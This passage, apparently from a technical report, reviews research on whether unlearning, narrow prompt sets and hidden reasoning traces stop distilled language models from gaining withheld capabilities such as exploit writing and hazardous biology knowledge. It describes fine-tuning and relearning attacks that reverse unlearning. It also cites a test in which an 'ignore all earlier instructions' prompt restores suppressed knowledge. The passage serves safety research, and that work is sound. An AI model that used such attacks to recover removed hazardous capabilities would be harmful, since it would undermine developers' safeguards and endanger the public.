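Leaving the withheld material out of the distillation text is not always enough, because an untreated teacher can reveal it through its probabilities on harmless text. Lee and colleagues found that leaving it out worked for Korean, which looks nothing like English. In a preliminary experiment with children's stories, where kept and withheld text looked alike, the student did well on the withheld material without having seen any. Suppose that a company has two data centres, and the developer removes every sentence that gives the location of one but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. When the teacher predicts the place name in that sentence, it gives high probability to both locations, and logit distillation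 passes on both.

### How a poor teacher leaks

A capability can also come back if the teacher's unlearning worked badly. In the arithmetic case, the student was supposed to learn addition and subtraction but not multiplication and division. The original model scored 87.5% on the first pair and 86.8% on the second. The scores fell to 80% and 1.3% after unlearning with MaxEnt, and to 62% and 6.8% with RMU. RMU therefore removed less of the multiplication and division skill than MaxEnt did, and did more damage to addition and subtraction. The student distilled from the RMU teacher relearned multiplication and division quickly.

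Even if the teacher scores zero, the capability could still leak to the student. For example, a teacher might always answer 7 × 8 with 54, but give 56 a probability of 0.2 and every other number less than 0.01. It would fail the question every time, but its probabilities would still contain information about the right answer. Over thousands of such questions, a student that learns from the probabilities could pick up most of the multiplication table.

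*Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) studies this kind of leak when the data has no pattern to learn. The teacher memorises random labels for random inputs. The student trains on the teacher's logits for some of those inputs and is tested on the rest. With enough logits, it can recover labels it never saw. If the teacher is a linear classifier, the simplest kind, each logit gives one equation in the teacher's weights, and enough equations determine all of them.

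Lee and colleagues also failed when they tried to remove a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees. They unlearned the ability in the teacher and distilled its logits into a new student, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. They think filtering would have avoided this. Exploit writing is probably more like trees in children's stories than like Korean, because it shares most of its vocabulary with patching and the two often appear in the same documents.

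For the hospital's teacher, then, a low score on exploit tasks is not enough. The developer should also compare the probabilities that the teacher gives to correct and incorrect continuations, including on ordinary security text. Damage to the kept skills is another warning sign. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) compares 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Unlearning that took place before the model's loss on kept text had risen by 0.1% mostly survived the attack, but the attack could usually reverse any later unlearning. These attacks were on the unlearned model itself, not on a student, but the results suggest that crude unlearning hides more of a capability than it removes.

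### Damaging the student instead of starting again

A fresh student is expensive, because it has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed UNDO, which stands for unlearn, noise, distil on outputs. It makes a copy of the unlearned teacher, damages the copy and uses it as the student. Each weight changes as follows:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

The mixing coefficient α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the old weight that is removed. The noise is a random number like those used to initialise a new network, and β scales it. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. The damaged copy then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the kept set or has gone through the training text once.

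A higher α destroys more of the latent capability but also more of the skills meant to be kept, so the student needs more training to recover. In the language case, resistance to relearning rose roughly in line with the compute spent, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before the gain was substantial. β mattered far less.

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the filtered-data baseline with 60 to 80% of the compute and with labels on 0.01% of the data. Closing half the gap in resistance between the unlearned model and the baseline took about 30% of the compute. That is a lot of compute for half the protection if the developer only wants to repair a finished model. A developer who already planned to distil into a fresh model needs extra compute only for the unlearning. However, UNDO starts from a copy of the teacher, so a smaller student would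 need a different starting point, which the published experiments don't cover.

Luong and Chen propose a method related to UNDO for removing a capability that the model acquired in fine-tuning. It requires the weights from before fine-tuning. The method moves the model a fraction ρ of the way back towards those weights and briefly retrains it on the kept data. This retraining restores most of what the kept data can support, but part of what came only from the withheld data stays lost. The method then measures how the predictions on withheld text changed, scales the change up by 1/ρ to estimate the predictions of a model that never saw the withheld data, and distils those predictions into the original model. After several rounds, the result was on average 3.7 times closer to such a model than the next best of eleven methods. The method would not help the hospital if the teacher learned to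 write exploits in pre-training.

### Hazardous knowledge in a larger model

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion weights, using the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. In both subjects, UNDO slowed relearning under the strongest of seven kinds of attack, whether the teacher had undergone MaxEnt or RMU.

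Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, dropped by an average of 4.88%. Other methods reached a similar balance between kept skills and resistance, so UNDO lost the clear lead it had in the small test cases. The researchers had to use a mild α of 0.25 because the model didn't recover from anything stronger.

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
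| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 0.25. The researchers blame too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google used to train the model. In the small test cases, recovering from an α of 0.6 had taken about 35% of the original training text for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. The researchers expect a large developer to do better with more compute and the original data. That is plausible, but the Gemma experiment can't confirm it.

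The researchers also had trouble with the training data, because WMDP's texts for the kept and withheld sides differ in many ways besides their subject. A model can learn to tell them apart by those other differences, and then the unlearning doesn't carry over to the test questions. The researchers had another model rewrite the texts as questions and answers in a uniform style. One of the withheld cybersecurity questions asks how address space layout randomisation, a defence that shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory, hinders an attacker. Staff at the hospital could reasonably ask that. A developer who uses a benchmark's withheld data also adopts its scope, so the labelled examples for unlearning should come from the developer's own scope.

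### Students that are already capable

The main limit of this approach is that the student has to start from random or badly damaged weights, while most practical distillation starts from a capable pre-trained model. If that model learned about exploits in pre-training, a teacher that lacks the skill may train it to stop showing the skill, but the skill will probably remain latent.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a capable student with 7 billion weights, Zephyr-7B-beta. The teacher was the model that O'Brien and colleagues had trained without text on biological threats. To protect the student's general abilities, Shang and colleagues combined on-policy distillation on WMDP-Bio material with ordinary training on instructions. For comparison, they applied RMU to another copy of the student. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems.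 The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before mathematics | WMDP-Bio after | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered teacher | 24.6 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Student after RMU | 28.1 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
| Distilled student | 31.3 | 32.0 | 51.4 |

The distilled student initially lost slightly less of the targeted capability than the RMU model, but the loss lasted. The tradeoff was lower general ability, especially in mathematics, where the student scored 17.9%, compared with 32.5% for the RMU model.

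These results are consistent with the finding that capable students relearn fast, because the fine-tuning here was harmless and nobody tested whether the student could relearn the withheld biology. The same paper gives a reason for caution, though it concerns a trait, the refusal of harmful requests, rather than a capability. Students distilled from a teacher with safety built into its pre-training kept refusing better than ordinary students when up to 10% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. At 20% the advantage was gone, while the teacher model itself, after ordinary safety training, remained much safer. I expect withheld knowledge to follow a similar pattern, staying out of the student during harmless fine-tuning but returning when someone deliberately tries to restore it.

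After distillation, a capable student can still meet the weaker standard of not showing the capability. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher is an ordinary model with a prompt that makes it act as though it knew nothing about Harry Potter. The prompt cut its score on questions about the books from 40.0 to 4.5. When the testers told it to ignore all earlier instructions, its score went back to 37.6. The same instruction raised the distilled student's score only from 6.0 to 7.3.

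A developer who publishes the weights needs more than this, and could try newer methods to unlearn the capability directly in the student. *RepSelect* (2026) reports tests of its method on three models with 8 to 16 billion weights. On the biology questions with an 8-billion-weight model, only that method achieved meaningful unlearning within a fixed limit on damage to other text. The method in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) generally slowed recovery more than its rivals when all started from about 40% accuracy on WMDP. But accuracy still rose substantially with more relearning, and the paper describes recovery as delayed, not prevented. It is hard to say which method is best because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out, no one has thoroughly compared all the types.

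That review also suggests running such methods during pre-training, and the suppression experiments by Glarou and Jaggi support the idea. In their largest model, suppression increased the amount of text needed for relearning twentyfold, while applying RMU after filtered pre-training increased it by only about half. A model can therefore be more resistant to relearning than the filtered-data baseline. A developer who distils into a fresh student could add suppression steps during distillation, but whether they would help as much there has not been tested.

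### How much slow relearning proves

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the assumption, made in all these comparisons, that slow relearning is a sign that the capability is gone. They prove that two models can give identical outputs, contain the same information and still relearn at different speeds, because speed also depends on how the weights represent what the model computes. In experiments with the filtered and unfiltered models from O'Brien and colleagues, they could eliminate or even reverse the difference in relearning speed without changing either model's behavior at release.

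Those experiments weaken the inference from how quickly a model relearns a capability to whether it still had it. They used short attacks and three random seeds, so they don't show that filtering is useless. In the test with the ideal teacher, fast relearning is strong evidence, but not proof, that the capable student still had its Korean, since it had certainly learned Korean earlier. The problem is worse for a fresh student that relearns slowly, because its developer knows only that the attacks in the test were slow, and someone else could try a faster one once the weights are public.

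## Choosing the prompts: does a narrow set of questions give a narrow student?

The most natural way to limit a distillation is to leave the teacher as it is and ask it only about permitted subjects. The hospital's developer would collect prompts about logs, misconfigured servers and patches, and would never ask for an exploit. This takes far less work than unlearning, and it would work if a student learned only about the subjects of the prompts.

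Researchers have mostly tested the idea with harmless subjects. For example, they train a student on mathematics prompts and test it on programming, which stands in for a capability they would want to withhold. The results depend on the form of distillation, the teacher and the student, but students often improve a lot in subjects the prompts don't cover.

### Learning mathematics without mathematics prompts

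Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used on-policy distillation and varied the subject of the prompts among mathematics, programming, science and instruction following. The smaller of their two main students was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an open reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights. Two of its teachers, JustRL and Nemotron, were copies of the same model that had been trained further by reinforcement learning, JustRL on mathematics and Nemotron on several subjects.

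The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests. The student scored 8.8 before distillation.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Subject of the prompts | Student's score after | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 19.3 | Science and instructions | 17.5 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron | 16.7 | Science and instructions | 14.9 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron | 16.7 | Mathematics | 15.8 | 0.89 |

The student learned more mathematics from JustRL using only science prompts than from Nemotron using only mathematics prompts. Li and colleagues had removed every question labelled as mathematics from the science prompts, though physics and chemistry problems still involve calculation.

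Abilities also spread from mathematics to programming. After training on mathematics prompts alone, both main students came close to their same-origin teachers on LiveCodeBench, a test of competition programming. In *Beyond Prompt Count*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) independently ran much the same experiment with JustRL and the 1.5-billion-weight student, using about 17,000 mathematics prompts.

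| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19.22 | 32.34 | 34.69 | 0.85 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 35.92 | 40.28 | 40.47 | 0.96 |
| Short programming tasks (HumanEval+) | 54.34 | 64.25 | 64.56 | 0.97 |
| Competition programming (LiveCodeBench) | 13.50 | 19.21 | 19.36 | 0.97 |

If programming had been the withheld subject, this distillation would have completely failed to withhold it, since the student closed more of the gap there than in mathematics. Part of the gain may reflect a trait, brevity, rather than programming skill. Before training, the student's answers on LiveCodeBench averaged 14,946 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 11,783. The test cut answers off at 16,384 tokens, so many of the student's were probably left unfinished, and learning only to be briefer would have raised its score. Li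 and colleagues allowed up to 96,000 tokens and still saw clear gains in programming. In science, they saw the student get worse under JustRL, while Wang and colleagues saw it improve. The different token limits may explain that disagreement too.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the teacher has to be able to solve the problems. They made one set of 25,000 mathematics problems that the teacher solved in all four attempts, one of problems it never solved, and one of problems chosen at random. Students trained on each set reached nearly the same accuracy. Selecting problems by whether the student could solve them also made little difference. With Polaris-7B, a stronger mathematics model, as the teacher, the student averaged 41.4% whether it trained only on problems it always solved, only on problems it never solved, or on both. On-policy distillation therefore seems to pass on the way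 a teacher reasons more than its answers. A developer would gain no protection by keeping only the questions that the teacher gets wrong.

### Why the subject matters so little

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the training set to one mathematics question. They again used JustRL and the 1.5-billion-weight student, which wrote 64 answers to the question for every update. After 300 updates, the student's average on three mathematics tests had risen from 59.1 to 68.5, closing 69% of the gap. Training on the full set of about 17,000 questions raised it to 69.8. A question that the student never solved worked as well as one it always solved.

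Fu and colleagues explain this by pointing out that the teacher scores each token given all the text before it. The student therefore learns from partial answers, and one question can lead to a huge variety of them. They sorted partial answers into 200 clusters, using the teacher's internal representation of each. Answers to the single question reached 71.5% of the clusters that full training reached. Answers to 16 varied questions reached 98.9%, and the student did as well as with the full set. Many of these clusters presumably contain general steps, such as planning, checking a result or giving up on an approach, which come up in programming as much as in mathematics.

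They then tried two replacements for the mathematics questions. One was a blank message followed by the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The other was a collection of 192,824 general chat prompts, of which a rough filter classed 0.17% as mathematical. With either replacement, the student's mathematics score was within about a point of its score with the full set of mathematics questions. The blank message may have worked because this student descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, and may produce mathematics when the prompt contains nothing else. That explanation is less convincing for the chat prompts. In either case, a reviewer who read every prompt before training would have found almost no mathematics.

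The choice of prompts still has some effect. Wang and colleagues distilled a teacher trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics into Qwen3-4B, the model the teacher had started from. The student's mathematics score rose from 15.47 to 46.51 with 48 mathematics prompts, and to 30.89 with 48 programming prompts. The teacher scored 48.33, so the student gained 0.94 and 0.47 of the teacher's improvement. With a teacher trained on programming instead, the student scored higher in mathematics after programming prompts (34.06) than after mathematics prompts (24.84). Using programming prompts halved the transfer from the mathematics teacher, but the hospital's scope allows a share of only 0.1 on tasks like crashing a program.

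A narrow set of prompts did withhold some abilities almost entirely. In another of their experiments, the teacher was better than the student at using software tools and at following precise instructions about the format of an answer. Mathematics prompts closed only 5% of the gap in tool use and none of the gap in instruction following. Instruction prompts raised the student's instruction-following score from 30.42 to 42.56, above the teacher's, but its score on short programming tasks fell from 81.48 to 68.29. That student was narrower partly because it had lost some programming skill. Tool use and instruction following both depend on particular formats, which a student is unlikely to practise while solving equations. Exploit writing seems closer to programming than to either of these abilities.

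### Shared origin

All the same-origin teachers so far started as copies of the student. Li and colleagues count Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as having different origins, although one company released both, because neither was made by further training the other.

Cross-origin students gained mainly in the subject of the prompts. Both main students became clearly better at programming when a cross-origin teacher taught them with programming prompts rather than mathematics prompts. In another pair, Qwen3-32B used mathematics prompts to teach a fine-tuned version of the Qwen3-8B base model. The student improved on mathematics problems in English and Chinese and on chains of linked problems, but its programming barely changed. A cross-origin teacher can also teach poorly. The 7-billion-weight student learned much less mathematics from the stronger Light-R1-14B than from Polaris-7B, which had started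 as a copy of that student.

To find out why, Li and colleagues compared the teacher's 16 most probable next tokens with the student's. Same-origin pairs shared more of them at the start, and the overlap grew during training. In cross-origin pairs it stayed flat or shrank, even though both kinds of training minimised the same divergence. A same-origin student appears to move closer to its teacher in general, while a cross-origin student appears to do so mainly on text like its training text. Shared origin also matters when a student picks up a teacher's preference from bare sequences of numbers, but a preference is a trait rather than a capability and may spread differently.

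Other results don't support the rule this suggests, that planners should choose a teacher of different origin. Wang and colleagues distilled Qwen3-30B-A3B into Qwen3-4B, a cross-origin pair by the strict definition. The student's LiveCodeBench score rose from 17.71 to 26.79 after mathematics prompts and to 27.10 after programming prompts, so the subject made almost no difference. The teacher scored 33.14. *SimOPD* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 base model improved on three tests of science and general knowledge after learning mathematics from a larger Qwen3 model. That evidence is weaker, because the student began at 14.1% on GPQA, a four-option test where guessing would score 25%. Some of its gain may have come from learning to give its answer in the required form.

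The students' earlier training may explain the conflict. Before distillation, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of only 557 tokens per LiveCodeBench problem, and afterwards it wrote thousands. It could improve in every subject just by learning to reason at length. The fine-tuned 8-billion-weight student had already trained on many long worked solutions, so it had less to gain from this.

Origin may also be a proxy for whether the two models think in compatible ways, which is what matters according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper compares two teachers with broadly similar scores, and the one whose likely next tokens overlapped more with the student's was the better teacher. Two models of different origin can still be compatible, so a developer has to measure how far transfer spreads for a given pair.

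### Sending each subject to its own teacher

Developers often combine several expert teachers by sending each prompt to the expert in its subject. A security company might use one teacher for patching and another for reading logs, and hope that the student doesn't pick up the second teacher's skill at exploits.

Li and colleagues found that each teacher influences the student well beyond the subject it teaches. In one experiment, Nemotron taught mathematics, and JustRL, the better mathematician, taught science and instruction following. When JustRL's share of the prompts rose from half to about three quarters, the student's mathematics average rose from 15.8 to 16.5, even though it saw fewer mathematics prompts. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the average reached 17.5 when JustRL was the only teacher and there were no mathematics prompts. Scores in science, programming and instruction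 following also moved towards those of whichever teacher had more of the prompts.

Li and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight student Light-R1-14B as its mathematics teacher and Polaris-7B as its teacher for science and instructions. More strangely, the more mathematics prompts they used, the worse the student did on all four mathematics tests. Polaris-7B is very good at mathematics and shares the student's origin, so the student was also learning mathematics from it through the other prompts, and the added mathematics prompts took the place of those. Li and colleagues warn developers not to treat this kind of routing as a strict capability or safety boundary.

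### Training on the teacher's text

Sequence distillation can look much narrower. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from worked solutions by Qwen3-32B, filtered to those with the correct final answer. The other learned by reinforcement learning, guided only by the correct answers, without a teacher.

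| Test | Before | After sequence distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Competition programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Answering questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The distilled student got worse at programming, conversation and following instructions, but gained 13 points in science. This is poor evidence that narrow prompts limit which capabilities distillation passes on, because the student lost skills it already had and improved in a subject the prompts did not cover.

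Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such students had not trained for long enough. They used the same base model and 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern, with strong gains in mathematics, limited gains in programming and science, and losses on following instructions. When they continued to eight passes, scores in several other subjects dipped at first, then recovered and ended above where they had started. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, GPQA from 44.1 to 63.3 and instruction following from 64.2 to 68.9.

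Ren and colleagues also trained a student on programming problems instead of mathematics problems. Its score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 14.7 to 60.3, compared with 66.0 for the student trained on mathematics, so programming problems gave almost nine tenths of the gain. Using fewer problems did not keep the student narrow either. With the same batch size and number of updates, eight passes through about 2,500 mathematics problems led to higher scores in programming and science than one pass through all 20,480.

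In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) trained students from the older Qwen2.5 family on reasoning traces from Qwen3-235B-A22B, using mathematics prompts for one group and general prompts for the other. On general tasks with free-form answers, students with 1.5 billion weights scored 38.3 when trained on mathematics and 60.5 when trained on general prompts. At 14 billion weights, the scores were 69.2 and 74.2, and the two groups were level on general multiple-choice questions. Students trained on mathematics answers without traces did not show this deficit. The general set was also more than four times as large (1.3 million examples against 300,000), which may explain part of the difference.

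Capabilities also spread outside school subjects. Training on permitted answers in one field has closed about 40% of the gap in a nearby hazardous field that was withheld.

### How all these results can be right

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in training method. In on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own text. In sequence distillation, it learns to imitate the teacher's text, which can disturb unrelated behaviour. Huan and colleagues measured how far training had moved the model's next-token probabilities on an instruction-following test. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.283 after distillation on solutions without traces and 0.019 after reinforcement learning. During the dip that Ren and colleagues describe, training has already disturbed the student's behaviour, but the student has not yet learned reasoning habits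 that work in other subjects. A developer who tested only at that point could mistake an undertrained student for a narrow one.

The teacher's origin also has an effect in the same direction. All the sequence-distillation experiments used teachers that were cross-origin by the strict definition, while the most complete transfer in on-policy distillation came from teachers that had started as copies of the student.

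What the student already knew also matters. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the 14-billion-weight model gained broadly from the mathematics solutions, while the 1.7-billion-weight model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics. The smaller model tended to copy the length of the solutions without their substance. Boizard and colleagues likewise found the largest deficits in their smallest students. But Li and colleagues found their wide transfer in a student that was also small. It had already trained on long reasoning, and its same-origin teachers reasoned in a similar way, so it had less to learn before it could benefit.

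The studies also use different baselines. Li and colleagues compare the student with its teacher, Huan and colleagues compare it with the same model before distillation, and Boizard and colleagues compare it with a student trained more broadly. A student can do worse than the broadly trained one and still have gained much of the withheld skill.

### New ability or latent ability

A student that improves at programming after training on mathematics prompts may already have had the programming skill in latent form, rather than received it from its teacher. The training may have brought the skill out by getting the student to work through problems before answering.

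Several results favour this reading. Wang and colleagues used 48 programming prompts to distil a teacher that scored 45.27 on GPQA, a science test. The student's score on that test rose from 45.52 to 61.81, and its average answer grew from 458 tokens to 3,432. They did not establish that the longer answers caused the gain, but the student can hardly have copied it from a teacher that scored no higher than the student did before training. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement learning raised programming scores by almost 11 points without a teacher. Ren and colleagues trained their 14-billion-weight model on solutions to an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose from 44.1 to 53.0 and its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 43.8, although the game involves neither science nor programming.

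There is also evidence that the teacher contributes something. When Fu and colleagues replaced the teacher with reinforcement learning on the same single question, the student gained less than half as much. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the student's scores followed those of its particular teacher, even when that meant getting worse. But neither result shows that the student acquired a new ability. A teacher's feedback on every token may just bring out an existing ability faster, and a student's scores could follow its teacher's up or down because it copies the teacher's reasoning habits.

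In same-origin pairs, the teacher is particularly unlikely to have new abilities, because it was once identical to the student. The teacher's later training either added or brought out whatever separates them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* similarly cautions that a teacher's higher scores don't mean it has new knowledge to offer.

For general reasoning skills, the latent reading explains more of the evidence. It should not be extended to facts, because a student can't recall the details of a software flaw it has never read about, and none of these experiments tested whether such facts pass through unrelated prompts.

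The missing control is a student that never learned the withheld subject, such as one trained on filtered data. Researchers could distil the same capable teacher into this student and an ordinary one, using the same permitted prompts. If both improved on the withheld set, the teacher must have passed something on. If only the ordinary student improved, the prompts probably brought out what it already knew. But the filtered student might fail only because it lacks the background to learn from the teacher, so the experiment also needs a teacher that never learned the withheld subject. If an ordinary student improved as much with that teacher as with the capable one, the improvement must have come from what the student already knew.

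A developer would need to know where the ability came from to decide what to change. If it came from the teacher, unlearning in the teacher should help. If it was latent in the student, even a teacher entirely without the ability could bring it out, so the developer needs a different student.

### What a planner should do

A planner should choose prompts to raise the score on the capability being kept, and should not count on them to keep the score on the withheld capability low. In the hospital's case, prompts about patching will probably also improve exploit writing, because the two share so many steps.

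Before distillation, the developer should test the student on the withheld set, letting it reason at length. Suppose the student scores 10 on exploit tasks when it answers at once and 25 when it reasons at length. Any distillation that teaches it to reason at length will then tend to raise its score towards 25, whatever the prompts are about.

The developer can then run a pilot with three sets of prompts: the permitted ones, the permitted ones without those closest to the withheld tasks, and general chat. If the withheld score rises as much after general chat as after patching prompts, no choice of prompts will keep the withheld capability from the student, and the developer has to change the teacher or the student. If dropping the closest prompts lowers the withheld score much more than the kept score, the narrower set is worth using. For on-policy distillation, a few dozen varied prompts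 per set should be enough, though each run needs its full number of updates.

The developer should check both scores at several points in training and again at the end, because of the dip after the first pass. The tests should also allow answers long enough for the student to finish, or a change in length will look like a change in skill. If there is more than one teacher, the developer should test each one on exploit writing, including any that will only be given prompts about logs.

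## Choosing how much of the teacher's reasoning the student sees

After choosing the prompts, the developer has to decide how much of each response the student will train on. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes this output as a sequence (s₁, s₂, …, s_k, a), where each s is a reasoning step and a is the final answer. The student can train on the full sequence, on a summary of the steps followed by the answer, or on the answer alone.

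Commercial providers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, partly because the full reasoning makes the model easier to copy. A developer who wants the student to learn only certain skills is concerned more narrowly with whether hiding the reasoning hinders learning of the unwanted skills more than the wanted ones.

### Why the working teaches more than the answer

One reason is that reasoning traces contain much more text than answers. In *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026), a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, answered multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. Its traces averaged 18,734 characters, while each answer was a single letter, so a student trained only on the answers has almost nothing to imitate.

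A language model can also do only a limited amount of computation for each token, as *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) points out. A student that answers 17 × 24 at once must do the whole multiplication before it writes anything. If it first writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, only an addition remains. Training on answers alone teaches the student to write 408 immediately, so it may stop writing steps it knows how to write.

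Traces also include things that a finished solution leaves out. Suppose the hospital's teacher must explain 400 failed logins. Its trace might start with the hypothesis that someone is guessing passwords, then contain the evidence against it, which is that every attempt comes from one internal machine at regular intervals, and then a check for an automated job with an expired password. The final answer would mention only the expired password. The trace shows how to propose an explanation, look for evidence against it and try another, which is as useful for breaking into a server as for diagnosing one. Such habits may partly explain why mathematics prompts alone can improve a student's programming.

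### Structure and content

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which part of a trace the student learns from. They collected 4,618 correct solutions to mathematics problems from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. They altered the traces in different ways and trained a copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For comparison, they trained one copy on traces that reached wrong answers. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests.

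| Training traces | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "let me think again" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

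Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that structure is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact, but the claim about content is too strong. Training on correct traces added 9.6 points, and training on traces with wrong answers added 6.4, a third less. However, most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems. The student solved three fewer of them when trained on the traces with wrong answers, which could be luck.

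The evidence on structure is firmer. Shuffling all the reasoning steps eliminated the entire gain from training, and even on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the student scored 81.8, down from 84.8 before training.

The student that saw only the final write-up also ended below its starting score, although each write-up explained the solution step by step. A tidy explanation seems unable to replace the false starts and corrections. When the researchers deleted two thirds of the steps instead of all of them, the student picked up a trait, the look of careful reasoning, without the capability. It used phrases like "wait" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but it scored only 53.5.

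This makes filtering traces by subject a less promising way to limit a student, because a filter can remove every sentence about exploits and leave the order of guessing, checking and backtracking intact. But the student in this experiment already knew a lot of mathematics, so the traces may mostly have brought out ability it already had. Li, Cao and colleagues also made all these alterations to mathematics traces and tested the students on mathematics, so the table can't show whether structure learned in one subject works in another.

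### Full traces against summaries

A summary of the teacher's reasoning keeps some of its structure but is much shorter. Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers. They then had two smaller models shorten the traces to 9–21% of their original length while trying to keep the essential steps and insights. The table shows the accuracy (%) of three students trained with LoRA on the Qwen teacher's output, on tests covering mathematics, science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge.

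| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama-3.3-70B | Shortened by Ministral-3-14B | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces gave the best result for every student with both teachers, but shortened traces retained 89% to 96% of that accuracy. Those percentages overstate how much the students learned from them, because the students could already answer some of the questions and Griot and colleagues don't subtract that. Most of the questions are multiple-choice and probably need less reasoning than a hard security problem. Cutting each trace off at the same length usually gave worse results than rewriting it to be shorter, so the rewriting must have preserved some useful reasoning. A provider that writes summaries for its customers may leave out more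 of the reasoning than these rewrites did.

OpenAI ran the comparison closest to the hospital's problem, described in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026). The teacher, a model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, did coding and defensive security work. Two students started from the same model, but one trained on the full traces and the other on the summaries customers see. Both then had a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below are percentages for the largest token budget, about 520,000 tokens, and come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the work. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as web browsers, and SEC-bench Pro also tests security skills.

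| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

OpenAI concludes that large amounts of full traces from permitted work can teach skills beyond that work, and that protecting those traces limits the transfer. The student that saw full traces did score higher on offensive skill than the student that saw only summaries. But the second student still reached 73% of the first's final score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro.

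The SEC-bench Pro scores also show that testing a student right after distillation can mislead. The student trained on summaries scored 1.5% at that point, and an evaluator could have concluded that it lacked the skill. After a little reinforcement learning, it scored 30.6%. Javaheri and colleagues found the same pattern with some defences against copying.

With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed: the student trained on summaries scored 18.0%, and the one trained on full traces scored 13.6%. The most likely explanation is that the full-trace student reasoned at greater length and may have run out of tokens before it finished. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, students trained on full traces wrote 3 to 19 times as much as those trained on shortened ones. An evaluator who tested only with the small budget would have thought that full traces were the safer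 choice.

日本時事新聞's account doesn't give the student's score before distillation or after reinforcement learning alone, which can raise programming scores considerably without a teacher. So it's impossible to tell how much of either final score came from the teacher.

The account also doesn't mention a student trained on full traces from an unrelated subject, such as chemistry. If chemistry traces raised the ExploitBench score just as much, the security content of the traces would make no difference, and a provider would gain nothing by hiding only its security traces.

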